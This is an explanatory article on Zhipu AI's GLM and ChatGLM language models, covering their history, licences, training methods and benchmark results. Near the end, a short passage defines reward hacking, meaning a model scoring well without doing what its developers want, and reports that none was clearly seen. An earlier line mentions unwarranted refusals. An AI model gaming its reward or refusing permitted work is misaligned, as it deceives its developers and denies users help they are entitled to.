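# Zhipu AI's GLM and ChatGLM models, from GLM-130B to GLM-4.6

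## The company and its models

GLM, short for General Language Model, is a family of large language models from Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and now uses the name Z.ai abroad. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. The first GLM appeared in a research paper in 2021. The newest, GLM-5.4, became available to paying users in November 2026.

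The GLM family matters mainly because anyone can download and run most of its models, and Zhipu cannot take them back afterwards. The models also perform well. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, ranked it first among freely downloadable text models. Zhipu's model card for the next version, *GLM-5.3*, reports almost the same score on a standard coding test as Kimi K3, from the rival Chinese lab Moonshot (88.2 against 88.3). On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. Zhipu is also a test case for governance. It signed the Seoul commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024, and since January 2025 it has been on the US Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to sell it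 US-controlled goods.

### How the models work

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. Zhipu's first public chat model, in 2023, had 6.2 billion, and GLM-5, in 2026, has 744 billion.

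Pretraining, the first of two training stages, adjusts a model's parameters so that it better predicts a huge body of text, which for GLM-5 was 28.5 trillion tokens. The GLM family takes its name from a 2021 variant of this method called blank infilling, in which the developers removed stretches of a passage and trained the model to restore them. Later GLM models kept the name but predict the next token, as most of their rivals do.

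Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. Much of it today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained towards the attempts that score well. Post-training alone can change a model a great deal. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 but scores 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, up from 46.2. Developers also add many of their safeguards at this stage, including training and, on a hosted service, filters intended to make the model refuse harmful requests.

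The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Zhipu's first chat model had a window of about 2,000 tokens, roughly three pages of English, and GLM-5.2 accepts a million. systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)* (2026) cautions that a model that accepts a million tokens may not make good use of all of them. Long windows matter most for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Every file an agent opens and every error message it receives takes up part of the window.

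Open weights are parameters that the developer publishes for anyone to download and run, usually without the training data. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters and can retrain it, for example to change which requests it refuses. In practice, the limit is hardware. Willison gives the download size of GLM-5.2 as 1.51 terabytes, which fits about 750 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Quantization reduces the size by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits, the same model would need about a quarter of the space, at some risk to accuracy. The four-bit edition of ChatGLM-6B ran in about 6 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary gaming computer can provide.

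Since 2025 Zhipu's main models have also used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters, called the active ones, are used for each token. Most of GLM-5's layers have 256 experts each, and eight of them are used for each token, so about 40 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters are active. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, but all 744 billion have to be kept in memory because the next token may use any of the experts.

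### From a Tsinghua laboratory to Z.ai

Members of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department, founded Zhipu in June 2019. Tang Jie, a professor there, had created AMiner, a search engine for academic research, in 2006, and the group's early work was on social networks and graphs. Most accounts name Tang and Li Juanzi as founders. According to systems-analysis.ru, the company's listing documents also name Liu Debing, Xu Bin, Wang Shaolan and Zhang Peng, who is now chief executive. Work on GLM began in 2020.

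Zhipu still has ties to the university. Tang and Li both co-wrote the GLM-5 technical report of 2026, and the company and the laboratory released many of the early models jointly. In 2023 Zhipu raised 2.5 billion yuan, about $350 million, from a group that included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. In May 2024 a Saudi fund, Prosperity7, joined a $400 million round that valued the company at about $3 billion. The Beijing Municipal Government also supports the company enthusiastically. Its *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) describes the models' use in government services, finance, manufacturing and healthcare.

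In China the company has always been called Zhipu (智谱), which some researchers translate as "Wisdom Spectrum". Abroad it was Zhipu AI until July 2025, when it took the brand Z.ai. Its official English name became Knowledge Atlas Technology later that year, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong under that name in January 2026. In July 2026 it announced another change, to Z.AI Co., Ltd., the name that appears in Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026). In June 2026 the company still used "Zhipu AI" in the copyright line of its licence for *GLM-5.2*.

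### The releases

The table lists the main text models and leaves out the many models for images, speech and video. Sizes and context windows for the open-weight GLM-4 models from 2024 and 2025 come from Zhipu's page for the *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), and sizes for GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 come from its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Model | Date | Size | Context window (tokens) | Licence |
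|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | March 2021 | up to 0.5B in the paper, later 10B | — | research release |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130B | about 2,000 | custom, research only |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6.2B | about 2,000 | custom |
| ChatGLM2-6B | June 2023 | 6.2B | up to 32,000 | custom |
| ChatGLM3-6B | October 2023 | 6B | 8,000, with a 32,000 version | custom |
| GLM-4 | January 2024 | undisclosed | 128,000 | closed, hosted only |
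| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 9B | 8,000 (base), 128,000 (chat), 1 million (one variant) | custom |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | April 2025 | 32B | 32,000, extendable to 128,000 | MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355B, 32B active | 128,000 | MIT |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 355B, 32B active | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 355B, 32B active | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B, 40B active | 200,000 | MIT |
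| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 744B, 40B active | 200,000 | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744B, 40B active | 1 million | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | same base as GLM-5.2 | 1 million | custom, close to MIT |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | undisclosed | 1 million | weights promised |

Published sizes for the GLM-5 models range from 743 to 754 billion parameters. Zhipu gives 744 billion, while Hugging Face, the website where most people download the weights, lists 753 billion. The difference probably depends on whether the count includes an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up the model's output. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers besides this one, and a typical layer holds nine or ten billion parameters, about the size of the gap.

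Zhipu used to publish weights on the day it announced a model, but it now gives subscribers to its coding service access first. They got GLM-5.2 three days before the weights came out, and GLM-5.3 eleven days before. Zhipu spread the release of GLM-5.4 out further. Subscribers got the model on 23 November, and Zhipu promised wider access only after a safety assessment, with the weights to follow "responsibly", according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Zhipu opened the API, which lets other companies' software call the model, on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

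GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship with a "Loop Transformer", a design that passes the text through the same layers more than once to do more computation with a given number of parameters. Unlike GLM-5.2, it can also take in images. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that at launch Zhipu had published neither the model's parameter count nor any benchmark results. Zhipu's management expects to launch a much larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December, according to the Yicai reporter 吕 (2026) in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*.

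### What the licences allow

Until 2025 Zhipu wrote its own licences. The one for GLM-130B allowed only non-commercial research. ChatGLM-6B was free for academic work, and businesses could use it commercially after registering with Zhipu. Its licence also prohibited certain uses, including military use and anything that might undermine China's national security. GLM-4-9B kept the registration rule for commercial use. Under these terms, users could inspect and modify the models.

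In April 2025, with GLM-4-32B-0414, Zhipu switched to the MIT licence, a short, standard free-software licence. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the model, provided they keep the copyright notice, and it gives no warranty. It requires no registration and lists no forbidden purposes. Zhipu was following a trend that Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, trace to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which used a custom licence for its V3 model and then chose MIT for R1, after which many Chinese developers adopted MIT or the similar Apache 2.0.

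The move to the MIT licence clearly benefited developers, but Zhipu lost whatever control the old terms had given it. That control was probably slight, since a registration form does little to stop someone who has already downloaded the file. The old licences did, however, give Zhipu a legal ground for objecting to a military user, which the MIT licence does not.

GLM-5.3 moved part of the way back. Its licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition, which noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) sets out. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service, and whose group has revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months, must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers. Products with the model built into a specific feature are exempt, as are services that only pass requests to another host. The clause therefore applies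 to the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone else. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash came out under the plain MIT licence. If the review is meant to prevent misuse, the clause is an odd remedy, because a small group with bad intentions can download the same weights without a review.

### Qingyan and the August 2023 clearance

Most Chinese users know Zhipu through its chatbot, Qingyan (智谱清言), which was built on ChatGLM2 and opened to the public on 31 August 2023. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, determined that date as much as Zhipu did. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which apply to services for the public in mainland China, had taken effect on 15 August. Any service able to sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots, must undergo a security assessment and file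 its algorithm with the regulator.

The Measures also impose ongoing duties on the provider. Training data must come from lawful sources, and using personal information requires consent or another legal basis. Output must "uphold core socialist values" and must not incite subversion of the state. The provider must take steps against discrimination, and when it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and report the content.

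Chinese press reports named eight developers in the first group that the regulator cleared: Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime, Baichuan, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu. Being cleared alongside Baidu and ByteDance was a major commercial gain for a four-year-old company, because competitors without clearance could not open their chatbots to the general public. Clearance was no longer rare by the end of 2024, when the regulator had cleared 302 services.

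The clearance is limited evidence of safety. It shows that Zhipu satisfied officials that Qingyan's answers, data handling and complaint procedures met the rules. A national standards committee published the technical standard for such assessments in February 2024, and it gives a fair idea of what they involve. Assessors ask the model a sample of test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The 31 risks listed in the standard mainly concern content, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy and trade secrets. An outsider can learn little from a pass about whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, or how it behaves as an unsupervised agent. The clearance also covers the service, not the weights. ChatGLM-6B had been free to download since March 2023, five months before the Measures took effect, and anyone who ran it on a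 private machine did so without Qingyan's filters.

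## Training experiments from GLM to GLM-4

In 2021 researchers usually chose between two kinds of language model. Google's BERT, released in 2018, reads text in both directions and classifies it well but is poorly suited to writing. OpenAI's GPT models write well but read only from left to right. *GLM* (Du, Qian et al., 2021) proposed blank infilling to train one model for both classification and writing.

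### How blank infilling works

Take the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" and treat each word as one token. A training step on it runs as follows.

1. The training program cuts out random spans, say "sat" and "the mat", and leaves a blank marker in place of each. The remaining text is "The cat ___ on ___".
2. The model reads the remaining text in both directions, so it can use "on" to interpret "cat" as well as the reverse.
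3. The program shuffles the spans. Suppose that "the mat" now comes first and "sat" second.
4. The model writes the spans back one token at a time. It predicts "the" from the remaining text, then "mat" from the remaining text and "the". When it reaches "sat", it can also use "the mat".

Training adjusts the parameters to make the correct spans as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Z_m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_{\theta}\left(s_{z_i}\mid x_{\text{corrupt}},\,s_{z_{<i}}\right)\right]$$

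$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $m$ for the number of spans and $x_{\text{corrupt}}$ for the text with the blanks. $Z_m$ is the set of all orders of the spans, $z$ is one order drawn at random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The $i$-th span in that order is $s_{z_i}$, the spans already written are $s_{z_{<i}}$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives the correct span. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the span's tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. For the order in the example, the sum is log p(the) + log p(mat) + log p(sat), plus a term for each span's end marker.

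GLM also gives every token two position numbers to mark where it belongs. The first is the token's place in the text with the blanks. "The", "cat", the first blank, "on" and the second blank are numbered 1 to 5, and a token from a missing span takes the number of its blank, so "sat" gets 3 and both words of "the mat" get 5. The second number is 0 for the remaining text and counts up from 1 inside each span. Neither number indicates how long a missing span is, which is useful because the length of an answer is rarely known in advance.

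The blanks averaged about three tokens and covered 15 per cent of the text. Filling such short blanks trains a model to understand text but does little to teach it to write, so Du and colleagues also trained versions with a second task, in which a single blank covered between half and all of a passage. When the blank covers the whole passage, the task is the same as ordinary next-token prediction.

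### Comparisons with BERT, T5 and GPT

To compare GLM with BERT, Du and colleagues trained models of BERT's two sizes, 110 million and 340 million parameters, on the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT and for a similar time. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, the smaller GLM averaged 70.7 against BERT's 66.1, and the larger one averaged 77.0 against 72.0.

These gaps reflect two changes, because the models also answered in different ways. BERT used an ordinary classifier, an extra layer that picks a label, while GLM filled in a blank. To judge a film review, for example, GLM read the review followed by "It's really ___" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad". Du and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a design at a time. The table gives the results for the larger model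 size.

| Model | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| GLM | 77.0 |
| GLM with a different marker for each blank | 76.0 |
| BERT answering by filling in blanks | 73.2 |
| BERT with a classifier, original version | 72.0 |
| BERT with a classifier, retrained by Du and colleagues | 71.2 |
| GLM with a classifier | 70.0 |
| GLM without shuffled spans | 68.5 |

GLM leads by 3.8 points when both models fill in blanks but is slightly behind when both use a classifier. Blank infilling therefore helped only when the test task resembled the training task, a narrower benefit than readers might infer from the headline scores.

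Shuffling seems to matter most, since removing it lowered the score by 8.5 points. But the drop was very uneven across tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 74.0 to 54.5, little better than guessing, while on ReCoRD, a reading test, it did not fall. The variant with a different marker for each blank also makes the importance of shuffling less certain. Du and colleagues describe T5, a Google model that also learns by filling in blanks, as roughly GLM with such markers and without shuffling. If their variant left out shuffling too, as this description implies, then separate markers recover nearly all of the loss and shuffling is not essential.

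The comparison with T5 was less controlled because the two models had different training data. A GLM trained on 158 gigabytes of text scored 82.9, while a T5 with more than twice as many parameters scored 81.2.

Du and colleagues trained a GPT model on the same data as GLM and measured how well each model predicted unseen text. A GLM trained only on short blanks could not do the task. With long blanks added, it still did worse than a GPT of the same size, and it needed about 25 per cent more parameters to come close. Adding long blanks also lowered its SuperGLUE average from 77.0 to 75.7. The combined model was therefore worse at writing, which is most of what a chatbot does, than a model trained only for that, and worse at language understanding than a GLM trained only on short blanks.

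### Training GLM-130B

The next GLM was nearly 400 times the size of the larger model in these comparisons. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) set out to build an open model at least as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. They had 768 Nvidia A100 processors, spread across 96 servers, for 60 days. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens, about half English and half Chinese, between 6 May and 3 July 2022. The English text came from the Pile, a public collection, and most of the Chinese text came from WuDao, a similar collection.

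Blank infilling supplied 95 per cent of the training tokens. In 70 per cent of those sequences the model wrote everything after a certain point, and in the other 30 per cent it filled in short blanks. The remaining 5 per cent of tokens came from 74 sets of tasks with instructions, such as summarising a text or answering questions. For about the first 23,000 steps, roughly half the run, the mix mistakenly included some task sets that Zeng and colleagues had meant to leave out.

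Keeping the training stable was the hard part. More than 30 trial runs at this scale failed before the final one. The usual sign was a sudden jump in the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and only some runs recovered. Much of the trouble came from 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast but limits the size of the numbers it can handle. The format Zeng and colleagues used cannot represent a number above 65,504, and some intermediate results in a model this large exceeded that limit. Another 16-bit format has a wider range, but it used about 15 per cent more memory and did not run on older processors, which they wanted to support.

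The GLM-130B team tried several ways of normalising (rescaling) the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Training crashed early with Pre-LN, the standard choice. It also collapsed with Sandwich-LN, which had stabilised a 4-billion-parameter image model. Training was stable with DeepNorm, which multiplies a layer's input by √(2N), where N is the number of layers, then adds the layer's output and normalises the sum. GLM-130B has 70 layers, so the factor is about 11.8, which gives a layer's input more weight than its output.

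The other remedy concerned gradients, the quantities that tell the training program how to adjust each parameter. Zeng and colleagues noticed that a collapse usually came a few steps after a spike in the gradients, and that the spike usually began in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training, that layer's gradients were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. So they shrank them, by replacing the embedding $E$ with

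$$E' = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{stop}(E)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(E)$ holds the same numbers as $E$ but counts as a constant when the program computes gradients. The two parts add up to $E$, so the model's output does not change, but the gradient is only $\alpha$ times as large. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, most of the spikes disappeared. The final run diverged only three times, all late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped each time.

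GLM-130B scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, slightly above GPT-3's 43.9. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2 against GPT-3's 76.2. It also did much better on a sample of 24 difficult tasks without worked examples (13.3 against 4.4), but the gap nearly closed with three examples per task (15.1 against 13.2). These were strong results for an open model in 2022, although the scores are very low by current standards. An outside evaluation, Stanford's HELM benchmark, also found in November 2022 that the model matched GPT-3 in several respects, according to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

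It is harder to say how much of this was due to blank infilling. Training a second 130-billion-parameter model for comparison would have cost too much, so Zeng and colleagues used a 10-billion-parameter GLM instead. They credited GLM's method with 73 per cent of the improvement on LAMBADA and 90 per cent on MMLU. But the baseline appears to be a GLM restricted to reading from left to right. A model trained to read both ways may perform worse under that restriction than a GPT trained left to right from the start, so the percentages probably overstate GLM's advantage over GPT.

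### Fitting the model on gaming cards

GLM-130B's 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Zeng and colleagues chose that size so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte processors. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 65 gigabytes, but the actual figure was about 70 because some parts of the model stayed at 16 bits. Four consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each hold 96 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the calculations. On these cards, the model generated 512 tokens in about 32 seconds.

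The method stores each parameter as a whole number between −7 and 7, and stores one scale factor for each row of parameters. The scale factor is the largest absolute value in the row divided by 7. If the largest is 0.70, the factor is 0.10, and a parameter of 0.26 becomes 3, which the program later reads back as 0.30. One very large value makes the steps coarser for the whole row. GLM-130B's parameters had few such outliers, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the model's tolerance of four-bit storage to this.

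The loss of accuracy was small. The MMLU score stayed at 44.8, and the LAMBADA score fell from 80.2 to 79.5. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the LAMBADA score fell from 64.4 to 48.3 at best.

Smaller GLM models lost much more. Four-bit storage cut the LAMBADA score of the 110-million-parameter GLM from 29.4 to 3.3, and that of the 2-billion-parameter model from 68.2 to 62.6. A developer who had tried the method only on the smallest model would have wrongly rejected it for the 130-billion-parameter model, and one who had tried Sandwich-LN only at 4 billion parameters would have wrongly adopted it. A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of one design choice at the size tested, but that effect may not hold in a much larger model.

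Some effects cannot show up in small models. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of data. On MMLU, a Chinese exam test and school mathematics problems in both languages, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. A change that improves mathematics would therefore appear useless in any model whose loss was still above that threshold. Models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size, which offers developers some help. However, the threshold of 2.2 is specific to these models and their data, so another developer could not simply reuse it.

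### From ChatGLM to GLM-4

GLM-130B could continue a text but was not made for conversation. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Zhipu turned to chat models. It pretrained the much smaller ChatGLM-6B on about a trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as GLM-130B had received. It then relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, further training on example prompts with good answers. The developers wrote most of these examples themselves.

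Zhipu also trained later models with reinforcement learning from human preferences, using annotators' scores of the models' answers for qualities such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. In the ChatGLM report, Zeng and colleagues found that real human prompts and conversations mattered more for fine-tuning than text from templates or other models. Preference training helped with remaining faults, such as unwarranted refusals and answers that mixed Chinese and English.

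ChatGLM2 was the same size as its predecessor but was trained on more and better data, 1.4 trillion tokens according to Zhipu's model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*. It also used less memory when generating text, because the parts of the model that look back over earlier text shared one set of stored data instead of each having its own. This made it 42 per cent faster and allowed longer conversations on the same hardware. ChatGLM3 was trained for longer on more varied data, and could also call outside functions and run code.

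| Test | ChatGLM-6B | ChatGLM2-6B | ChatGLM3-6B (base) | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.2 | 45.2 | 61.4 | 74.7 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 23.7 | 51.7 | 69.0 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 25.9 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.0 | 9.8 | 58.5 | 70.1 |

These scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the first model's are close to guessing on both exams. The size of the gains depends on how Zhipu ran the tests. The same report gives ChatGLM2's improvement on GSM8K as 571 per cent, while the scores in the table imply a seventeenfold rise. The progress is obvious either way, but Zhipu changed the data, the length of training and the methods together in each generation, so the table, unlike the 2021 ablations, doesn't show which changes caused it.

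For GLM-4, Zhipu used about ten trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, and gave extra weight to books and Wikipedia. Zeng and colleagues reported a score of 83.3 on MMLU for the May 2024 version, compared with 86.4 for the original GPT-4. They considered the quality and variety of the training data crucial, but admitted they had found no general principle for choosing data.

GLM-4 All Tools was a version of GLM-4 further trained to use a web browser, a Python interpreter, an image generator and user-defined functions. It first broke a request into steps, and if it could not complete the task alone, it chose one or more tools, called them in turn and used each result to decide what to do next. For example, when asked for the average growth of the world's population since 2000, it looked up the figures in the browser and calculated the rate in Python.

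GLM-4 was much better than ChatGLM3-6B at recognising when none of the available functions suited a question, scoring 84.2 per cent on a test of this skill against 5.4 per cent. With its tools, GLM-4 All Tools roughly equalled GPT-4 on mathematics and beat it at finding information online, 78.1 to 67.1. These were Zhipu's own tests, and the report contains no ablation of the tool training.

### The end of blank infilling

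Zhipu abandoned blank infilling in stages, and the clearest break came with ChatGLM2 in June 2023. The first ChatGLM still read the user's prompt in both directions, while ChatGLM2 read only from left to right, according to *源码解析ChatGLM2多轮对话训练方法的不足,以及改进方法*, by the developers of the fine-tuning toolkit Firefly. The code supports this, since the function that determines which tokens the model can use blocks all later ones, both in the ChatGLM2 code that a user quotes in someone652314's *chatglm2-6b微调过程中的attention_mask具体是如何实现的* and in the GLM-4-9B code in *flash_attention_2 (#51)*.

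A left-to-right model can also learn to fill in blanks if the missing spans come at the end, so reading in one direction does not show how Zhipu trained the model. The ChatGLM2 model card still mentions GLM's mixed training objective. By March 2024, Du and colleagues were training their research models with a design close to Meta's LLaMA, an ordinary next-token predictor. Yet three months later, the ChatGLM report still lists a two-part position code for GLM-4. Zhipu therefore probably changed the objective between mid-2023 and early 2024, but it did not announce a date.

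The ChatGLM report gives no reason either, though several are plausible. A left-to-right model can reuse its calculations for earlier turns of a conversation because later text doesn't change them, while a model that reads the whole prompt in both directions has to redo them after every message. Next-token prediction also trains the model on nearly every token in a text, whereas GLM-130B's mix of blanks required it to predict only about 40 per cent of them (0.3 × 15 per cent plus 0.7 × 50 per cent, if the long blanks covered half a sequence on average).

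Compatibility probably mattered too. Firefly's developers had put off supporting ChatGLM partly because its bidirectional attention needed special treatment, and a standard design spares outside developers that work. The main benefit of blank infilling, better scores on short classification tests, also mattered less once Zhipu's main product was a chatbot.

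## GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6: developer reports and outside benchmarks

Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 as a single model meant to use tools, reason through long problems and write software. Its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), explains the training in detail and gives scores on twelve public benchmarks. On average, the model ranked third among those Zhipu compared, which included the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time.

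### More layers, fewer experts

GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. A smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters, with 12 billion active. Zhipu gave the larger model more layers than two leading Chinese rivals but made each layer narrower.

| | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 355B | 671B | 1,043B |
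| Active parameters | 32B | 37B | 32B |
| Layers | 92 | 61 | 61 |
| Width (numbers representing each token) | 5,120 | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Experts per layer | 160 | 256 | 384 |

Zhipu chose a deeper model because deeper models reasoned better in its experiments. This is plausible, since each layer works on the previous layer's output and more layers therefore allow more successive steps. However, Zhipu published no scores for the comparison.

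Zhipu also gave GLM-4.5 about two and a half times the usual number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier text. The extra heads did not lower the training loss, but they consistently improved scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This result qualifies the earlier finding by Du, Zeng and colleagues that models with the same loss perform about equally well. Their models differed mainly in size, and a change of design can apparently improve reasoning without lowering the loss.

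### 23 trillion tokens in five stages

Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on about 23 trillion tokens, moving from general text to more specialised material and from short texts to long ones. The amounts in the table come from a talk by the Zhipu researcher Zhang (2025) in *Z.ai GLM-4.6*.

| Stage | Material | Tokens | Longest text (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web pages, books and other general text | 15 trillion | 4,096 |
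| 2 | More code, mathematics and science | 7 trillion | 4,096 |
| 3 | Whole software projects | not given | 32,768 |
| 4 | Worked solutions written by a reasoning model | 500 billion | 32,768 |
| 5 | Long documents and simulated agent sessions | 100 billion | 131,072 |

In the third stage, Zhipu joined files from the same project into one long text, along with bug reports and the changes that fixed them. A model trained on single files has little chance to learn how a change in one file affects another, which is much of what a software agent has to work out.

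Zhipu sorted web pages by quality, discarded the worst group, and trained on the best group more than three times. Many pages generated from templates scored well, so Zhipu added a filter that compares pages by meaning and removes near-duplicates. It still used blank infilling in one part of the training, on source code.

### Training separate experts and merging them

Post-training began with three separate copies of the model, one each for reasoning, agent work and general chat. These "expert models" are complete models, unrelated to the experts inside a layer.

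1. Zhipu fine-tuned each copy on a small set of example answers with long written-out reasoning.
2. It improved each copy with reinforcement learning in its own field.
3. The three expert models answered a large number of prompts. Zhipu discarded answers that were repetitive, cut off or wrong, and tool sessions that did not reach the required result.
4. Zhipu trained the base model on millions of the remaining answers. This is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the output of others. Some of the examples had no reasoning, so the merged model learned both to think at length and to answer at once.
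5. A last round of reinforcement learning improved the merged model's general behaviour.

When Zhipu removed the half of the training prompts with the shortest answers, the model's results in mathematics and science improved by 2 to 4 per cent. Training on four answers to each remaining prompt, instead of one, improved them by another 1 to 2 per cent.

For reinforcement learning, Zhipu had the model attempt each problem several times and compared the attempts with one another. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average:

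$$A_i = r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r(x,y_j)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $K$ attempts and $r$ is the score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

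A problem is useful for training only while the model sometimes solves it. Zhipu started with moderately hard problems, then switched to ones that the model had failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model kept improving after the switch, while one that stayed on moderate problems levelled off.

Zhipu tested three other choices in the same way:

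- **Length of answers.** Earlier research had recommended raising the limit on answer length in steps. Zhipu found it better to allow 64,000 tokens from the start. The model had already learned to write answers of that length, and limits of 32,000 and then 48,000 made it lose an ability that it never fully recovered.
- **Averaging in code training.** Counting every token equally, instead of every answer equally, sped up learning and discouraged very short, formulaic answers.
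- **Science questions.** A small set of multiple-choice questions checked by experts worked much better than a mixture of uneven quality.

Zhipu ran these comparisons on a smaller experimental model, not on GLM-4.5, and reported them mostly as training curves. Like Sandwich-LN before them, the choices that performed best may not work as well in a much larger model.

For agent training, Zhipu used tasks that a program could check. It rewarded web-search attempts if the final answer was right and coding attempts if the software passed its tests. An attempt with a wrongly formatted tool call stopped at once and scored zero. Because attempts can take a long time, Zhipu ran them separately from the updates to the model, so that one slow website did not leave the other processors idle. Zhipu also alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. After a round of reinforcement learning, the improved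 model wrote new example answers, Zhipu fine-tuned the starting model on them, and the next round began from the fine-tuned model with harder tasks.

The final round used about 5,000 prompts, with scores from fixed rules, human preferences and other models. In roughly the first 1,000 steps of training on following instructions, Zhipu saw no clear sign of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. Some faults, such as mixing languages or repeating text, occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of answers, so Zhipu collected prompts likely to provoke them and penalised the faults directly.

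### GLM-4.5's scores

The table shows Zhipu's results for agent and coding tasks. In TAU-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. In BrowseComp, it has to find facts that are hard to find online. In SWE-bench Verified, it has to repair real software, and in Terminal-Bench, it has to complete tasks on a computer's command line.

| Test | GLM-4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI o3 | Kimi K2 |
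|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench, shop | 79.7 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| TAU-bench, airline | 60.4 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| BrowseComp | 26.4 | 14.7 | 49.7 | 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 25.0 |

GLM-4.5 performed well on a wide range of tasks with about half the parameters of DeepSeek's models. But its developers overstated its results when they wrote that it beat existing open models "across the board". In their own tables, Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-235B scored higher on AIME 2024 (94.1 against 91.0), on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (81.1 against 79.1) and on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench (78.2 against 72.9). The TAU-bench scores also depend on a second model that plays the customer. Zhipu wrote its own improved instructions for that model, so the scores may not be comparable with those reported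 elsewhere.

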